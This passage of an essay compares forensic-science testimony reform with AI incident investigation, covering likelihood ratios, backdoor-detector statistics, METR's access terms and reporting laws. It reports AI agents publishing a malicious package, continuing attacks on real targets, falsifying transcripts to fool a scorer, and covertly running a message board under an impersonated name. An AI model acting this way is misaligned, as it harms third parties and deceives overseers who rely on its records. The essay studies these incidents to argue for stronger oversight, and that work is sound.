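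The phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" came from lawyers. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016) traces it to a 1935 case in which a lawyer asked a witness whether he could determine with such certainty why a boat had capsized. In 1969 a federal appeals court linked the phrase to admissibility without defining it. Neither *Daubert* nor the federal rules require it.

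A standard law dictionary defines the similar phrase "reasonable medical certainty" as more likely than not, or above 50 percent. The commission, a federal advisory body, thought jurors would more likely take it to mean 95 percent certainty, or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An expert who is 51 percent sure and one who is 99.9 percent sure could both use the phrase honestly. The commission voted, with 86 percent in favor, to advise lawyers and judges to stop requiring it. It wanted experts to describe the examination, the uncertainty in the data, and the basis and limits of their opinion.

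PCAST went further that September and listed claims that judges should never allow, including "negligible" error rates and a chance of error so remote as to be a "practical impossibility".

### What the Justice Department tells its examiners to say

The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows federal fingerprint examiners to give one of three conclusions: source identification, source exclusion or inconclusive. They may not claim 100 percent certainty, a zero error rate or a match to the exclusion of all other sources. They may mention how many comparisons they have done in their careers to show experience, but not as a measure of accuracy. They may not use the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires it.

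These are real improvements, but the department still defines an identification as the examiner's opinion that the probability of different sources is "so small that it is negligible". PCAST had objected to the word "negligible". Forensic Resources also concludes that the department's language goes beyond what the data support.

The definition has a second problem, because the probability that two prints have different sources depends on more than the prints. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey give an example with guns. Suppose a comparison yields a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but the gun came from a list of 100,000 guns equally likely to have fired the bullet. The odds that this gun fired it are about 1 to 10. If the list had only four guns, the same comparison would be close to conclusive. The examiner can report what the marks show, but needs the rest of the case to say how probable it is that the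 gun fired the bullet.

The rules bind only the department's own examiners, and examiners elsewhere still use older wording. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the expert reports and testimony in one Australian case. Every expert gave at least one categorical conclusion, for example that prints were "identical". Only one, a biologist, put a number on the strength of the evidence.

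### Words with numbers behind them

Some forensic scientists use a *verbal scale*, which assigns a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. On one British scale, "strong support" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. Hicks and colleagues advise DNA experts to give the number before the phrase, and point out that anyone who understands the number doesn't need the phrase.

Different scales can use different phrases for the same ratio. A ratio of 90 counts as "moderate" support on that British scale, but two psychologists, Lee and Wagenmakers, call anything from 30 to 100 "very strong". An expert who gives the phrase without the ratio should at least say which scale it comes from.

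A bigger problem is that examiners often choose the phrase by judgement, without calculating a ratio. To see what ratios would fit their answers, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey reanalysed bullet comparisons from the FBI and Ames study of 173 volunteers. They placed each pair of bullets on a scale according to how strongly the examiners' answers favoured a common source. They then calculated how much more often same-gun pairs fell at that point than different-gun pairs did. These four pairs all came from the same gun:

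| Examiners who answered "identification" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 30 of 52 | 5 |
| 30 of 41 | 33 |
| 36 of 38 | 5,106 |
| 26 of 26 | 117,563 |

Most examiners used the same word, "identification", for all four pairs, although the evidence was more than 20,000 times stronger for the last pair than for the first. A juror who hears that word can't tell which kind of pair the examiner compared.

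Face comparison has the same problem. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) applied the method to four sets of tests. For one pair of photographs, 30 of 57 examiners reported "strong support" for the same person, but the calculated ratio was about 27. The highest ratio for any pair was 506, about half of what "strong" requires on the British scale.

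These ratios are rough. The statistician Geoffrey Morrison objected that a model built from the pooled answers of many examiners may not describe the one testifying. The researchers replied that they wanted to check the verbal scales, not to supply ratios for real cases. Some of the face tests were also deliberately hard.

The very high ratios deserve even less trust. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 30,000 different-gun comparisons without an error to show that false identifications happen less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The FBI and Ames study had only 8,640 comparisons that measured accuracy, so the figure of 117,563 comes mostly from the assumed shape of a curve.

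### What jurors hear

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested 541 people on DNA and shoeprint evidence. An expert explained the strength of the evidence with the chance of a random match, a likelihood ratio or a verbal phrase. Stronger DNA evidence produced more guilty verdicts in all three formats, but stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave the chance of a random match.

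Most participants also misread the testimony. Thompson's slides for NIST show that about 64 percent made the *source probability error*, mistaking the chance that a random person would match for the chance that the defendant is not the source. About 46 percent made the *defence attorney's fallacy*, dismissing the match because other people would match too. Many made both errors, and only 12 percent made neither. Among those who made only the source probability error, 32 percent voted to convict, compared with 15 percent of those who made neither error. The error may have led them to convict, or people already inclined to convict may have found the faulty reasoning more persuasive.

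Verbal phrases can also be misread. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes experiments in which Kristy Martire compared numbers with verbal equivalents. She identified a "weak evidence effect", in which people who read that evidence gave "weak" support for guilt sometimes took it as a sign of innocence. People make this mistake less often with a numerical ratio of 4.5, because it is plainly above 1.

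Stating a method's error rate only sometimes changes how jurors vote. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, surveyed 897 mock jurors. Stating an error rate reduced guilty votes for fingerprint evidence but not for voice comparison, which participants already distrusted. People seem to learn most from an error rate when they had assumed the method was nearly perfect. Jurors may make that assumption about some AI tools too, though the study did not test this.

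Most of these experiments used short extracts. According to *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, Bali and Martire gave people an entire expert report and found, contrary to earlier studies, that the format had no significant effect. If the result holds up, experts lose nothing by using the most accurate format, but they can't expect it to prevent misunderstanding by itself.

### Should examiners give numbers at all?

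The Justice Department's 2016 draft and its 2018 rules for fingerprints barred examiners from stating any numerically calculated certainty. Since 2020, the department has let examiners give a number if they base it on "relevant and appropriate data".

Opponents of numerical conclusions worry about false precision, because "a likelihood ratio of 10,000" sounds like a measurement when it may be a guess. The British forensic regulator considers ratios above 1,000 unlikely where data are limited. Supporters answer that people interpret words in too many ways, and that nobody can check a phrase like "strong support" against test results unless it has a numerical range.

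An examiner without data should not give a number, but should not say "extremely strong support" either, because that is also a claim about how strong the evidence is. PCAST's rule works well here. The examiner should state the error rates if good studies exist, and otherwise should not testify or, if testimony is necessary, should tell the court plainly that the evidence is lacking.

### A worked example: the backdoor detector

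Suppose an investigator runs a detector on a model that has caused harm, and the detector reports a backdoor. In tests, it flagged 90 percent of backdoored models and 1 percent of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is

0.90 / 0.01 = 90

so this result is 90 times more probable if the model has a backdoor than if it doesn't. To find the probability that this model has one, the investigator also needs to know how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector would give these results on 100,000 models:

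| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 8 percent.

An expert who says "the false positive rate is 1 percent, so we are 99 percent sure that someone tampered with this model" commits the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The detector flags only 1 percent of clean models, but 92 percent of the models it flags are clean. The same mistake applied to fingerprints or DNA is called the source probability error.

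The result has raised the probability from 0.1 percent to 8 percent, which is a good reason to look for the trigger. Arguing that the result is worthless because the detector would also flag 999 clean models is the defence attorney's fallacy.

Nobody knows what share of models really have backdoors, and the share may be higher among models that have already caused harm. Hicks and colleagues suggest showing the court how a finding would change several different starting points:

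| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.01% |

The expert can defend the ratio of 90 and leave the choice of row to the court, which hears the other evidence. An auditor who reports a clean result should use the last column. In the 1 in 1,000 row, a model that passes is very probably clean, but this was already very probable before the audit.

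If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 8 percent would rise to 89 percent, provided the two detectors make their mistakes independently.

Showing a jury the table of 100,000 models is better than showing the ratio alone. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a 2025 trial with 329 people. Participants found likelihood ratios harder to understand than counts of people, and they rated a medical test as more accurate when it was described with ratios.

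### Anthropic's claim about belief

AI investigators have already had to correct an overstatement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explained the attacks partly by the models' beliefs, stating as fact that Claude "believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation". It also judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test setup was more at fault than the model.

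The July account did contain hedges. Anthropic said that its understanding might change, warned against drawing conclusions from a comparison of three models, and reported that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. But like Moses, it expressed doubts about other points and attached no caution to its statement about what Mythos 5 believed.

The evidence at that point was mainly the transcript, which supported a narrower statement: "In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 usually described the internet as simulated." That the model believed this is a second claim, and that it attacked because of the belief is a third. A reader has to accept all three to conclude that the setup was more at fault than the model.

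In September Anthropic withdrew the claim, admitting that it rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". It said it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it had found them only six days before it published. Anthropic was right to disclose quickly. The affected companies needed to know what Claude had done to their systems, but Anthropic could have told them that without explaining why Claude did it.

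The September wording is much more careful. For example, Anthropic says its readings of the model's internal state only "weakly" suggest hidden doubts. But the claim that Mythos 5's actions were "consistent with the model knowing" it was on the real internet is still a problem. The jury in Barry George's first trial heard the same phrase, "consistent with", used about the particle in his pocket. Readers can't tell from it how much less likely the same actions would have been if the model had not known.

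### How METR stated its limits

METR had only six days on site to investigate a much larger incident, and it claimed less. It opened its August report with a statement about OpenAI's redactions, called its answers "preliminary", and said it was less confident in its understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents.

It also stated its doubts about particular findings. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and it had not seen them discuss a shared budget running out, but it says it doesn't know the reason. It also mentions a researcher's suggestion that training might have taught the agents to cooperate, and adds that checking this was outside its remit. Readers can see the finding, the rival explanation and why METR prefers one or leaves the question open.

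METR's wording has weaknesses too. It often says it "cannot rule out" something, which is true of almost anything and doesn't indicate how likely it is. The phrase is more useful where METR adds a judgement, as when it calls material tampering with the message board "unlikely". METR warns that its analysis agents made mistakes but gives no error rate. Its headline figures also come many pages before most of the limits, so a journalist who copied only the opening would miss them.

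### A paragraph for an incident report

Investigators can avoid much of this by putting the finding and its limits in the same paragraph. For the PyPI attack, it might read:

> Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. We do not know whether the model sincerely thought these systems were simulated or had doubts and carried on regardless. Our tests favour the second explanation, because stronger signs of the real internet changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. We read the transcript, questioned the model, and restarted it from two points with edited evidence, using AI graders to classify the results. Nobody has measured how often these methods give the wrong explanation, so we put no probability on ours. We replayed only short parts of the run, with simulated replies from the internet. We have not found a cause in the model's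 training. We would change our view if similar signs of a real target usually made the model stop in complete runs, or if investigators who had not seen our conclusion graded the same replays differently.

The first sentence describes what happened and can be quoted on its own. The explanation comes later, alongside a competing one, and the last sentence gives other investigators something specific to test.

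When a method has a known error rate, the conclusion should give the counts behind that rate. For a backdoor detector, the investigators might write, "This detector wrongly flagged 5 of 500 clean models in tests, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 2 percent." At 2 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 45, and the chance of a backdoor falls from 8 percent to about 4 percent.

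## Giving investigators independence and making reforms last

An investigator can publish a paragraph like that only if nobody with a stake in the case can cut it. In 2009, most American crime laboratories belonged to law enforcement agencies, and the National Academy of Sciences committee considered this one of the field's main problems. Reformers on both sides of the Atlantic have since tried several ways of giving outsiders a say, and their results help in judging the arrangements AI companies now offer.

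### Five attempts at oversight

The committee's first recommendation was to create a National Institute of Forensic Science, a federal agency that would set standards, enforce accreditation and fund research. It wanted the institute outside the Justice Department, because a department that prosecutes people has a conflict of interest when it judges the evidence against them. Congress never created the institute. Senator Patrick Leahy's later bills would have put a forensic office inside the Justice Department, and those failed too.

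| Body | What it could compel | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Forensic Science | Would have enforced national standards | Proposed in 2009, never created |
| National Commission on Forensic Science | Nothing, since it advised the Attorney General | Began in 2013, closed in 2017 |
| NIST's standards committees | Nothing, since their standards are voluntary | Began in 2014, had approved more than 200 standards by 2025 |
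| Texas Forensic Science Commission | Accredits laboratories, licenses analysts, investigates complaints | Began in 2005, gained most of its powers later |
| Forensic Science Regulator, England and Wales | Can demand information and stop unsafe work | Began in 2007, had no legal powers until 2021 |

The national commission depended on the Attorney General's goodwill. Loretta Lynch accepted some of its advice. She required the Justice Department's laboratories to be accredited, and in September 2016 she told them to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty". Seven months later her successor, Jeff Sessions, let the commission's charter expire and suspended a planned review of FBI testimony in fields other than hair comparison. The department moved the commission's work to an internal group under a former prosecutor, and in 2018 issued new rules on what its examiners could say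 in court. Reform continued, but the department was now writing the rules for its own examiners.

NIST's committees have lasted longer, perhaps because nobody finds them threatening. A laboratory can ignore their standards unless its accreditor or state adopts them. PCAST complained in 2016 that independent scientists and statisticians had too little influence on the committees, where practitioners were in the majority.

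In 2009, days before Craig Beyler was due to present his findings on the Willingham fire, Governor Rick Perry replaced three members of the Texas commission, including the chair. Perry had let Willingham's execution go ahead. The new chair cancelled the meeting, and in 2011 the state's attorney general decided that the commission had no authority over evidence tested before 2005. But Perry could not abolish the commission, because the legislature had created it by statute. Later legislatures gave it control of accreditation and, from 2019, the licensing of analysts. It still can't decide guilt or bind judges, so courts didn't have to follow its 2016 recommendation to stop hearing bite-mark evidence until research supported it.

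The regulator for England and Wales spent more than a decade publishing standards it could not enforce. Many police forces missed its deadlines for getting their digital forensics and fingerprint work accredited. Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021, and a statutory code took effect in October 2023. The regulator can now investigate work that might endanger a fair trial, order changes, and ask a court to enforce the order. Experts must also tell the court if their work doesn't comply with the code. This duty may matter most in practice, because it gives the defence something specific to ask about.

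### What accreditation guarantees

Accreditation assessors check that a laboratory has written procedures, calibrates its equipment, trains its staff and keeps records that someone else could follow. By 2014, 88 percent of publicly funded American crime laboratories were accredited, according to a Justice Department census.

A laboratory can meet all these requirements with a method that doesn't work, or follow its procedures and still get a case wrong. The FBI laboratory was accredited when it identified Brandon Mayfield. The British company Randox Testing Services was also accredited. In 2017, the discovery that its staff had manipulated data cast doubt on about 10,500 drug tests. Washington, D.C.'s accredited laboratory linked cartridge cases from two killings to the same gun. Outside examiners hired by prosecutors rejected the match, and the accreditor suspended the laboratory in 2021.

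Accreditation makes mistakes easier to trace. The outside examiners in Washington could disagree with the laboratory because it had kept the cartridge cases and its notes. An accredited AI auditor would likewise have to keep its transcripts, its instructions to analysis agents and a record of the tool versions it used. But its accreditation would not show how often it misses flaws unless the accreditor also required blind tests like Houston's.

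### Reopening old cases

When a method fails, someone has to find the people whose cases depended on it. The Justice Department has done this badly. In 1996 it set up a task force to review the work of FBI examiners whom a colleague had accused of misconduct or poor science. The department's inspector general reported in 2014 that officials took almost five years to identify the 64 defendants on death row whose cases involved those examiners. Prosecutors decided whom to tell, and some defendants never learned that the examiners' work was in doubt.

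The later hair review had better terms. The government agreed to notify defendants, to offer DNA tests, and not to argue in federal cases that a challenge had come too late. But most of the convictions were in state courts, where local prosecutors had made no such promise. Texas addressed that obstacle in 2013 with a law that lets prisoners seek a new trial when the science behind their conviction has changed, though they still have to find a lawyer and prove their case.

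Massachusetts eventually made prosecutors responsible for reviewing convictions tainted by Annie Dookhan, a chemist in a state drug laboratory. She had faked results for years before the state closed the laboratory in 2012. For more than four years after that, defendants had to challenge their convictions one at a time. In January 2017 the state's highest court told prosecutors to review the affected cases and drop every one they could not or would not retry. Within about three months they had dropped more than 21,000.

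AI investigators have no comparable duty. Anthropic repeated its scan and corrected its July account voluntarily. An investigator who learns that an analysis agent overlooks deception should have to list every report that used that version, rerun the searches and notify everyone who relied on those reports. This ought to be much faster than retesting blood or hair, because software can reread stored transcripts in days. It is possible only if the transcripts still exist, so a rule about reopening cases must also set how long companies keep records.

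### The terms METR worked under

Nobody has a legal right to investigate an AI company the way METR did in 2026. METR relied on invitations, and the terms varied widely.

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, four incidents | Anthropic, pace of its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Eleven weeks |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff free to share confidential information | About 15 interviews and internal data |
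| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Not covered in Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI originally offered the team two days. It then invited the team back twice, once to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and once to provide a more complete dataset. The extra visits changed the findings, because the team discovered the falsified transcripts only on the last one.

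OpenAI also wrote the list of seven questions and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. According to METR, this left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated, and what it planned to fix. The team did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

The redactions were fairly mild. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI's feedback on structure, emphasis and tone is harder to judge, because readers can't see the edits METR made in response.

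METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Without that access, the team could not have reviewed so many transcripts in the time it had. A public body doing the same work would need a budget for computing as well as staff.

Anthropic's agreement on its own incidents is much better on paper. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. It has also published the transcript of the PyPI attack, which may prove more useful than any of the other terms because people whom neither organisation chose can check the analysis against it.

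In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". It said evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess, and named two other evaluators Anthropic works with, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Whoever runs the company next can drop such a pledge, just as Lynch's successor could drop the forensic commission's advice that she had accepted.

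### When the evidence is missing from the report

The first large result of that access was a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not an incident investigation. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

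Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states at the start that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

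That table is a safeguard, and the FBI's hair examiners offered juries nothing like it. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second reader would be most useful for evidence this ambiguous, but nobody outside the two organisations can see it.

A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but no reason to keep it from a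 committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument, and courts have accepted a similar one about forensic software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a murder defendant's experts examine a DNA program's source code, which its maker considered a trade secret, under an order barring them from disclosing it. Members of Parliament may not be the right people to assess details of model training, and a leak would be hard to undo. The committee could meet both objections by appointing two or three specialists with no ties to a developer. They would read the full report under a similar order and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

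### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the whole arrangement is misconceived because METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

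Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails, because a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas METR's access to Anthropic depends on an agreement with the company.

The comparison with accountants is less damaging to METR than Gyges suggests. A company pays its auditor, who can lose the fee by being too strict. METR is funded by donations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, though it can still lose access to a company's models and the free computing that comes with it.

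METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered misbehaviour by the internal models of four large developers, discloses that METR challenged fewer redactions than it might have because it needed good relations with companies. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. Companies had a "silent exit option" as well. If this let a company leave without public notice, readers can't know whether one with worse results dropped out. The 66 missing examiners caused the same problem in the first Ames study.

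In the Hugging Face report, METR says it was cautious because other companies may not invite outside investigators in after the next serious incident if those investigators are too harsh. The investigators say this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting and in discussions about redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. The concern is reasonable because, as Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to make this level of detail public. If it had refused, the public would have had only the company's own account.

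If investigators soften their reports to protect future access, readers should assume that the facts are somewhat worse than the reports suggest, but they cannot tell by how much. Police laboratories had the same problem with examiners who depended on detectives for their work.

Voluntary disclosure also failed in a more basic way. In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that the agents began posting on 26 May under the name of one of the wiki's administrators, at one point by registering a copy of the name that contained a Cyrillic letter. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that these agents had been doing ordinary web searches, so this behavior can start without a hacking exercise.

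Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face, partly because visits from OpenAI's network came right before the activity stopped. Those visits are good circumstantial evidence that somebody at OpenAI had noticed, but they don't show who knew or how seriously they took it. The impersonation began a month before the earliest date METR could examine, so METR's investigators could have done everything right and still not have learned that agents had built a message board before. Mowshowitz wants disclosure of such incidents to be mandatory.

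### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require some reporting, mainly of incidents that have already hurt someone.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
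| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The same | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure, once these rules apply |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after a loss of control or theft of a model, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours |

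A voluntary EU code adds firm reporting deadlines for the most powerful models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify, although it is less clear how the Act treats an unreleased research model.

The attack may not have been reportable in California. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if a model uses it against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The agents did falsify transcripts, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and came nowhere near that threshold. AISI's incident, in which a wary maintainer refused the malicious code,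 would be even harder to fit into these definitions.

The laws are therefore weakest on near misses, which offer lessons without the harm of an accident. American aviation has a better system. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names, and in return the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. A similar programme for AI would partly address METR's worry about deterrence, because companies would benefit from reporting early.

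Reporting also achieves little if no one can see anything beyond the report. California keeps the reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized annual summary. New York's shorter deadline will bring earlier notice, but three days after an incident a company will know roughly what its model did and almost nothing about why. Anthropic's retracted July explanation shows why a good rule would require the facts quickly and allow more time for the explanation.

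European law goes furthest in letting outsiders examine AI systems. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model. A company with a high-risk system will also have to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause of an incident. That would help the regulator in the example of the financial advice firm.

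### An investigation board or licensed auditors

METR has proposed a more systematic approach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

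In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI provided the transcripts and some answers from staff, but little else on the list. As long as the company decides what to provide, an investigator who asks for the full list may get only the parts that are convenient for the company.

Those who want a public body to decide usually point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. It can subpoena records and witnesses, it doesn't regulate airlines, and the law keeps its findings on probable cause out of damages suits. Manufacturers may supply engineers, but the board runs the investigation and writes the report. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so its influence comes mostly from its reputation for being right. The British forensic regulator had no powers and had trouble getting police forces to comply. This suggests that advice alone works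 less well in a young field, where the adviser doesn't have such a reputation yet.

The board also benefits from evidence that survives, an advantage no new agency could copy immediately. Aviation rules require recorders that can withstand a crash, and wreckage usually stays where it fell. An AI investigation board would need the power to make companies keep transcripts and preserve the models involved, or these would be gone before its investigators arrived.

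The United States has already tried a similar board for cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order, without subpoena power. The board produced a detailed and harsh report on a Chinese breach of Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Like the National Commission on Forensic Science, the board ceased to exist because an official could end it without asking Congress. A statute should set a future AI board's powers, budget and fixed terms of office. Perry's treatment of the Texas commission suggests that the statute should also specify the grounds for removing a member.

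California legislators have considered licensed private auditors instead. SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law, would have let the state approve organisations to certify AI developers, and early versions offered certified companies some protection in lawsuits. Private auditors could grow faster than a public agency and pay better salaries. But they would compete for developers' business, and a developer that wanted legal protection would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one. A state could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common levy.

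Licensing has another difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. She would rather companies published the evidence so that more people could argue about what it means.

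The forensic record supports her on the order of events. Many American crime laboratories were accredited before anyone had tested some of their methods, and accreditation made hair comparison look more respectable without making it more accurate. A state that wants to license AI auditors now could limit the first licences to questions people already know how to check, such as whether a company kept the records it promised or isolated its test environments. Before certifying that a model has no hidden objective, an auditor would have to show in blind tests that they can find planted objectives and clear models that have none.
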